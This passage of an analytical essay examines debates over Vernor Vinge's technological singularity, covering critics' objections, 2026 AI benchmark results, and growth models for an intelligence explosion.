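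He was probably right, but his argument supports most of Vinge's claim. The butterfly's rule also fails when people do something it doesn't cover, such as building a car park on the meadow.

| Objection | Can people forecast it? | Can people follow an explanation? | Can people imagine it from within? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: abstract thought is general | Partly, with less and less detail | Yes, at least in outline | Not addressed |
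| Sullivan: humans can compute anything a machine can | They can list possibilities | Yes in principle, but perhaps far too slowly | Not addressed |
| Bostrom: builders choose the values | The general direction, if the builders succeed | Partly, from the mind's aims | Perhaps not, as he accepts |
| Nielsen: physics and mathematics set limits | They can rule some outcomes out | Not addressed | Not addressed |
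| Finney: insects cope with humans | A few simple regularities | No, or very little | No |

None of the five shows that people could imagine such a life from within. Bostrom accepted that in this sense superhuman minds might be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. But this matters little for prediction, since a goldfish's owner can predict that it will come up for food without knowing what it is like to be a goldfish.

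### How far did Vinge move?

In 1998, Vinge noticed that the commentators mostly attacked the claim that the world afterwards would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could equal humans at all. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found "a more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

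It seemed plausible because the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's. Consciousness is probably a very small part of what goes on in a human mind, and people rely on unconscious processes for many things, including creativity. Vinge imagined a superhuman with far more complicated unconscious processes and, at the top, a decision-making part of roughly human depth. Such a being would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

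This concedes a good deal to Hanson, because a human could presumably hold a conversation with the top level. But people often don't know where their best ideas came from, and the top level might not either. It then could not explain those ideas, and the part of the mind that made it superhuman would remain hidden.

Vinge kept the second of his two points, that progress would become less understandable. Hanson found it hard to object to that. He replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word. Hanson now thought the central issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected a similar change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

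Vinge later moved away from Hanson's view. In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see beyond the event horizon, and he brought up the goldfish again. He also granted, much as he had to Lorrey, that this might not matter to people who became more intelligent on the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same point in 1982, telling Vinge he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it quite clear what was going on.

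The strong claim also fits badly with Vinge's own behaviour. He enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and he thought that doing so would be a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff. That view makes sense only on the milder claim because, as Bostrom pointed out, if nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody can tell which actions now would make it better.

### Does the idea repeat religious hopes?

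Sandberg complained that people stop thinking and discussions end when somebody says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He compared this to believers ending a discussion by appealing to the will of God. He thought that it also made people feel helpless. Hanson repeated the comparison and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for analysing the subject.

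Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes that humans can rise to a higher state, once through prayer or moral discipline and more recently through knowledge and technology. His examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the 1950s promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He observed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society. More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world, and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. Broderick (2012) later wondered whether the change might be "some secular mix" of the Apocalypse and the Parousia (the second coming of Christ).

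Some commentators shared these hopes. Brin said he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was too awful to accept. That explains why he would want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity.

Vinge was frank about his own bias. He told Brin he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He also felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments, and took this as a reason to be very careful. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies had presented something as both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true, but added that sometimes it is.

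He was right that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Alchemists longed to turn other metals into gold and had no good evidence that anyone could, yet physicists have since done it in minute amounts. But bias does affect how much weight to give a person's word. Suppose that somebody who longs for a singularity would have a 90% chance of predicting one whether or not it was coming. The prediction would then be no evidence either way, and listeners would have to look at the arguments instead.

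Brin's list is slightly better evidence than a remark about motives, because it contains promises that failed. But he chose the examples to illustrate disappointment, and a fair count would also include technologies that did what enthusiasts hoped. Vinge also risked being proved wrong by giving a date, which prophets can avoid doing. He told Kelly that if he was right, the Singularity would happen within fifty years, by about 2045. If he was wrong, he thought fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not happen.

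## Can machines surpass human intelligence at all?

Most of the 1998 commentators took human-level machines for granted. But Vinge recalled that most people he had talked to before then found such a machine harder to believe in than the jump from there to superintelligence.

If machines cannot surpass human intelligence, the first of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence will fail and Good's intelligence explosion cannot start. Biologists could still try to improve the brain, and people could still work more closely with computers.

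### Thinking and performing

In his 1993 essay, Vinge mentioned the "widely respected arguments" of the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose against machine minds, but he did not set them out.

In 1980 Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be as good as a native speaker's, yet he won't understand a word of them. A computer running a program does nothing more than this man, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

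Searle's Chinese room argument would rule out a machine that thinks, but it allows for one that performs as if it did, since the answers that come out of the room are perfect. Vinge sometimes wrote as if he needed both thought and performance, because he described the first superhuman computers as "awake". But a machine could design a better chip without understanding anything, so a runaway could still happen if Searle is right, though the machines in it would have no minds in his sense.

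Penrose's argument, if correct, would also prevent computers from matching some human abilities. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so they cannot simply be following such rules, while a computer can only follow them. He suggested that the brain uses some physical process, not yet understood, that no computer can simulate.

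Penrose's argument is weakest where it relies on the rules being consistent. Gödel's statement is sure to be true only if the rules never contradict themselves, and a mathematician who cannot check this for a very large set of rules cannot see that the statement is true either. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a machine that uses the same physical process as the brain. An ordinary computer might also beat mathematicians on nearly every problem they work on, which would be enough for most of Vinge's purposes.

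### Is faster hardware enough?

Engineers had more practical doubts, beginning with how much computing the brain does. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on building a thinking machine. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. In that case, Vinge wrote, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

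If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in about 20 years and by a factor of ten billion in about 66. One minority's estimate therefore implied parity in about 2012, and the other's in about 2058. If growth continues at this rate, a more powerful brain only postpones the Singularity. But Vinge also thought computers might never catch up if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, though it continued past then.

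Chislenko doubted that hardware parity with the brain would be enough. If researchers can already model the intelligence of a small insect, he argued, then a million times more memory and speed in forty years will only give them "a lot of very fast insects". His argument applies Vinge's own point about speeding up a dog's mind to the machines that were supposed to overtake humans. Further progress would need better designs. Either humans would have to invent these slowly, or machines would have to evolve them automatically. Chislenko saw great promise in automatic evolution, but expected slow test cycles and safety requirements to limit it in many fields.

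Vinge's version of the software objection was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the claim that the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) For example, if hardware effectiveness starts at 1,000 on some scale and doubles every two years, and software effectiveness is its base-10 logarithm, then software effectiveness starts at 3 and rises by only about 0.3 every two years.

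| Year | Hardware | Software | Software gain over the previous 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 | |
| 20 | 1 million | 6 | 100% |
| 40 | 1 billion | 9 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 trillion | 12 | 33% |

Each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same three points. As long as hardware improves at a steady rate, this rules out a runaway in software but not superhuman machines. If the best humans score 10 on this scale, software passes them in about year 47, much as the machine does in Sandberg's straight-line example.

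Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he called his statement of it "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But he took the underlying worry seriously enough to rank it second in September 1998, in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, though he gave no percentages. He also imagined an essay written in 2050, after no Singularity had occurred, explaining why that outcome had always been obvious. The essay would describe one large software project after another failing disastrously.

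He proposed a way to tell which future was coming. If people continued to build large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they began to get results by using non-deterministic, biological methods on very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

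The philosopher Jerry Ravetz argued that anyone who knows how computer systems malfunction will soon lose the fantasy of machines getting smarter and smarter. In the version that Bostrom also found in Jaron Lanier's writing, software grows so bulky and full of bugs that it cancels the gains from faster computers. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that this applies at best to classical AI, in which people write the rules and one error can stop the whole program. Brains work well in a wide range of conditions even though their parts are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly arranged, and a machine modelled on them could tolerate errors in the same way.

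On this point, events have favoured Vinge's biological alternative and Bostrom's position. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. A training program makes vast numbers of small adjustments to a network until its output improves. This also weakens Chislenko's argument, because extra hardware now allows more training as well as more speed. But it doesn't show that ordinary software has become easier to manage.

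### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described a possible future in which software projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers then stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new chip materials then stagnates too, partly because it depends on new computers.

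Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would be the last to stagnate. People would therefore have superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software able to make full use of the data. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity was. In his 2005 USENIX talk, he had imagined programmers in such a world relieved to finally have time to do things right.

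He then sketched three longer-term futures. One was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Another was a golden age in which population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. The third, which he called the Wheel of Time, was a cycle in which disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. He feared that the Wheel was much more plausible than the golden age. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk (2007), the Wheel's enduring heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who could recover lost tools. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best protection.

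Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and did not mean the talk as a retraction. He thought it reasonable that even in the golden age humans would eventually become something greater, though perhaps only after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

### The sceptics of 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report of well-known scientists' and technologists' opinions on the singularity. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel and namesake of Moore's Law, thought a singularity was unlikely ever to occur. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) also reports his view. Vinge had based his date largely on the hardware trend that Moore described, so Moore's doubt shows at least that one can accept the trend and reject the conclusion.

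But Moore's reason was that evolution gave humans hands and bodies as well as minds, and he didn't see how machines would match all that complexity even if they became intellectually superior. Vinge's definition requires only intellectual superiority. One could reply that a mind needs a rich body to develop, but Bostrom had already answered a similar objection. He pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal intelligence with far less contact with the world than cameras and microphones can give a computer.

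The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect a singularity. He noted that jet packs and underwater cities had also been easy to imagine, and that processing power does not magically solve problems. He was right that a vivid picture of the future isn't evidence that it will happen. But Vinge had also offered a trend and a mechanism, and Pinker's examples don't show a flaw in either.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later worked on theories of the brain, expected intelligent machines but not a runaway increase in their intelligence, because he thought they would need long training in each field, as people do. This is a good reason to doubt that the first machine will know everything within a day. It is less persuasive about later machines, because their owners can easily copy a trained program, while every human expert has to start from the beginning.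 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, allowed that a singularity might happen one day but doubted it would come within the next couple of centuries.

Ignorance about the brain encouraged such doubts. IEEE Spectrum quoted the neuroscientist Eric Kandel on how a brain makes a conscious mind: "No one has the foggiest notion." Engineers might wait a very long time if they had to copy the mind, but Kandel's remark would matter much less if they only had to match what it can do.

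### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves built a full argument on this ignorance. Their essay in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", replied to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the essay argues that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

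Allen and Greaves thought that all three would take too long. To understand the brain by 2045, neuroscience would have to speed up massively, but science advances irregularly, through unexpected discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself. They also thought that progress slows as knowledge grows, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation among neurons (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

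They thought duplicating a brain would run into the same problem. A scan shows where the parts of a brain are, but a working model also needs to reproduce how each part behaves. Similarly, they said, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate how it flies, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reports. They judged that AI research was far from building a mind from scratch, was not improving exponentially and faced its own complexity brake.

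Allen and Greaves objected to the predicted date of the singularity. In a passage reprinted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that "this kind of singularity might one day occur" but expected it to be very far off.

Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book whose title Allen's essay played on, and had cited only a 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book to answer earlier critics, who objected that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

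He also gave more specific replies about software and the brain. He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He argued that the brain's design has limited complexity because it has to fit into the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and he estimated that half of that describes the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns.

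The planning example shows that algorithms can improve, but it concerns one well-defined mathematical task and provides little evidence about general intelligence. The genome argument is better because it sets a limit on how much design there is to discover. But even a small amount of information can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination can be hard to guess even if it has only six digits. A genome also needs a living cell to build a brain, so scientists would have to understand how the cell reads it.

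A companion page, AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces the dispute to how fast the relevant understanding grows. Kurzweil thought it grew exponentially and Allen did not. Neither had a way to measure understanding, and AI Impacts judged that Allen's qualitative claims were not enough to determine whether slow progress would fall short by a particular year.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the assumption that either side needed this understanding, because scanners let people simulate systems that they don't understand. Allen and Greaves fairly answered that a simulation still needs to get the behaviour of the parts right. But Cannon's general point has held up better than his example. Researchers have since trained networks that write, program and prove theorems without first learning how the brain does these things. The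 complexity brake may describe neuroscience well, but it has not stopped the third of Allen and Greaves's routes.

### What machines can do in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

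METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, so an employer could not rely on it for such tasks. The tasks come mainly from software and related technical work, where a computer can check the result.

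On other tests, models now score close to the maximum. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. As models improve, Penrose's objection can apply to less and less of working mathematics. These results do not refute him, however, because he never named a finite list of problems that computers would fail to solve.

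Scores have risen even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% when it ran the model with its standard software, and at 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize said it was not claiming to have found artificial general intelligence.

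These results are strong evidence against the view that machines would never match humans at demanding intellectual work, but much weaker evidence for a superhuman mind. A saturated test cannot measure how far a machine is above the human level, and passing a test that most people can pass does not show that a machine is better than the best of them. Scores can also mislead. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, it found faulty problems and signs that models had seen some of the test's problems in training.

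### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in Fortune (2025) that larger networks were no longer bringing the promised gains. He recalled that the field's leaders had ridiculed him for saying deep learning was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had joked that even cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls.

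The 2026 scores are hard to reconcile with a general halt. They don't prove that size alone was enough, though, because laboratories also changed how they train models and what software they put around them. That software accounted for the entire gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, Marcus still disputed that Astra was a general intelligence.

LeCun has since moved closer to the view of the man he mocked. In an interview with the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to one method and doesn't deny that another kind of machine could succeed. If he is right, the Singularity may have to wait for a new design, but Vinge's conclusion could still hold.

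The best evidence for both critics is that AI systems' abilities are uneven. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how these systems excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones, whereas people who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Vinge's superhuman mind has to surpass people across intellectual work, so excellence at mathematics cannot make up for failures elsewhere. Still, a machine could change the world without being good at everything, especially if it is good at AI research.

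### How Vinge's dates stand

One of Vinge's two dated predictions of 1993 has already failed. The thirty years he allowed for superhuman intelligence ended in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The only available defence rests on the essay's abstract, where he predicted the "technological means" to create such a mind within thirty years. A defender could argue that the hardware was ready by then and only the software was late.

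Vinge's more careful range was 2005 to 2030. He was right that nobody would build a superhuman mind before 2005, and a little over four years of the range remain. The trend since 2023 makes the 2030 deadline look far more reasonable than it did to most sceptics in 2008 and 2011, but forecasters disagree about whether machines will meet it. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century, although the institute thinks recent results show that its typical expert substantially underestimates progress.

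Both groups were predicting general AI, which is a lower standard than a mind that far surpasses the best humans. Even if a superhuman machine arrived on the day Metaculus users expect general AI, Vinge would be wrong by nearly two years.

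## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one harder?

Good argued that machines could design better machines, and Vinge added that each round of improvement would take less time than the last. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson said that some people agreed because they imagined an engineer whose only task is to make himself 1% smarter. He would then think a little faster, so he would finish the next 1% a little sooner, and so on.

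Suppose the first improvement takes a week, and each later one takes as long as the one before it divided by 1.01. The sum of these infinitely many times is only 101 weeks, so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in just under two years.

Hanson pointed out that this story tacitly assumes the task stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. If each 1% gain in intelligence takes 1% more work than the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every gain takes a week and his intelligence grows exponentially. If each gain takes 2% more work, he slows down. After 100 gains he is 2.7 times as smart as at the start, but the next one takes 2.7 weeks.

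Hanson expected each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so the benefit of further schooling eventually shrinks. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise was steady. Computers had also made chip engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, so Hanson inferred that the engineers' work had become harder as they became smarter.

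The chip example is weaker than it looks because design software did only part of the engineers' work. Doubling the software's power therefore did not double the amount of research. Good's argument is about machines that do all of the work. But Hanson correctly saw that an intelligence explosion depends on whether the designers improve faster than the design problem gets harder.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

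In his 2010 defence of the singularity, Chalmers put forward a "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad sets out and disputes this thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 such generations, the latest machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original designer.

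The thesis has to hold through many generations. If each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level.

Chalmers thought that a 10% gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to a further gain of significantly more than 10%. His evidence was that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing important.

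Bostrom treated the problem as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the machine does the designing, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom's model of an explosion uses the last case, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaching infinity at 18.

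This is Hanson's hidden assumption in another notation. If adding one unit of intelligence takes an effort of 1/I, where I is the current level of intelligence, then a 1% gain adds I/100 units and takes the same effort at every level.

Bostrom drew his evidence for falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. He supposed that human designers apply roughly constant effort and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched Moore's Law and advances in software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to the system's capacity. This deduction is valid, so his argument depends on whether the effort really was constant.

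### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that starts with a low probability, and concludes that its defenders need strong evidence, not just a story in which it could happen.

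He also explains why ordinary exponential growth usually isn't enough for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take about 20 years. Chalmers and Bostrom would consider even that too slow to be an explosion, but Vinge would have called it a soft takeoff.

Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, which leaves the deeper, more cautious ones. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell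 by 15%.

His example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Research productivity, the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces, fell 18-fold for computer chips between 1971 and 2014. Moore's Law continued because companies kept putting more people and money into research, and by 2014 the same rate of doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" was a looser version of the same worry, without the figures.

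Thorstad argues that machines would face this problem too. Human research slows down partly because people struggle to keep up with a growing body of knowledge, and he accepts that machines would keep up better. But he argues that easy discoveries become scarce whoever does the research, because even a more capable researcher makes the easiest ones first.

He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. Physical constraints also slow growth, as chipmakers found when their circuits began to overheat and new factories started costing billions of dollars.

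The remaining reason is that intelligence may grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), whom Thorstad cites, looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

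This argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one at any level. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites critics to supply a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate. But companies greatly increased their spending on computing while it rose, so the trend doesn't show that intelligence grows as fast as the spending. Thorstad is right that nobody has a natural unit of intelligence, but this is as much a problem for his own claim that intelligence grows slowly as for his opponents' claims.

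### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's example. One is that Turing worked when computing had barely begun and easy discoveries were plentiful. A high return then doesn't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. The other is that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, which they would have to do to count as a step in the process.

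Both objections seem right. Turing is only one example, and a badly chosen one. The thesis could still be true, but Chalmers gave little reason to believe it.

Thorstad uses the finding on chips against Bostrom. Research effort rose about 18-fold instead of staying constant, so the history of Moore's Law does not show that recalcitrance fell as 1/I. This removes the evidence for Bostrom's hyperbolic model. Thorstad goes further and says that recalcitrance has been increasing strongly, but this conclusion depends on his additional claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

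Bostrom also gave five reasons why machines might be easy to improve once they reach the human level. Programmers who had copied a human brain into a computer might quickly find ways to simplify it. A machine might absorb the Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. Thorstad finds these three reasons plausible but sees no reason why the gains should continue for long, and notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from improving copied brains. Bostrom's other two reasons were that one clever insight might suddenly produce superintelligence, and that a machine's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad thinks both do little more than restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

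He dismisses the library too quickly when he says that humanity already has all this knowledge and that it has taken us only so far. No human has read more than a tiny part of it. Training on vast amounts of text has since given machines a surprising range of abilities, though not superintelligence. Machines also now do a substantial part of AI research, so self-improvement is less speculative than in 2014. It is still unclear how long such improvement could continue.

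### When does growth accelerate?

Progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) show this with an imaginary machine researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its own efficiency, so the same computers can run two such researchers.

Suppose that each researcher writes one paper a month and that the first doubling takes one researcher 2 papers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, progress slows down, because two researchers need 3 months for the second and four need 4.5 months for the third. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months if the pattern continues. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but whether progress speeds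 up or slows down depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster or slower than the number of papers needed for a doubling.

Economists have a general version of this test. The one in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a law of growth that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

Growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, for example how many hours of human-quality research a computer can do with a given amount of calculation. E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

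Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Roughly, r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

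Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, or about 13% less time. The doubling times add up to about 93 months, at which point the formula diverges to infinity. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
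| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |

Progress that slows down may still produce large gains. Even at 0.8, the technology improves about a thousandfold in 20 years. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7 with a first doubling of one month, which could happen if machines did far more research than people do now. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

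How quickly growth accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, which r alone doesn't determine. The example with r = 1.2 has a λ of 1.2, so doubling the research more than doubles the speed of progress, which is odd if researchers get in each other's way. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the formula diverges after about 179 months instead of 93.

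### Diminishing returns are not enough

Critics of Thorstad have used this reasoning against him. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper posted on an online forum for effective altruists, objected to a claim in his blog series about the paper. The commenter argued that research by machines may grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, in which case progress accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last, but added that the paper itself avoids the mistake. Another critic made a similar point, citing economic models in which growth is hyperbolic even though ideas get much harder to find.

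Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubt, and that he had never called them a decisive obstacle, since anyone can overcome them on paper by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He had asked the defenders for a strong argument that their growth assumptions are true, and he thought the best-known arguments did not provide one.

This is a fair answer to Chalmers and Bostrom, because neither of them estimated r. But it leaves the argument about ideas much weaker than it seems in the paper, where Thorstad warns that even a slight decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of improvement. The number of machine researchers would compound over the same cycles, so one has to compare the two effects.

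A field can show a large fall in research productivity and still have an r far above 1, as his own example shows. Moore's Law implies that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. That is about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, though they think these may be somewhat too high. Chips did not produce runaway growth because people did most of the research, and the number of researchers did not double whenever the number of transistors did.

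The participants also disagreed about how long the acceleration would have to last. One reader of the *Summary* saw no reason why a singularity should need more than a few days of it. A defender of the paper replied that a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, whether or not the acceleration continues.

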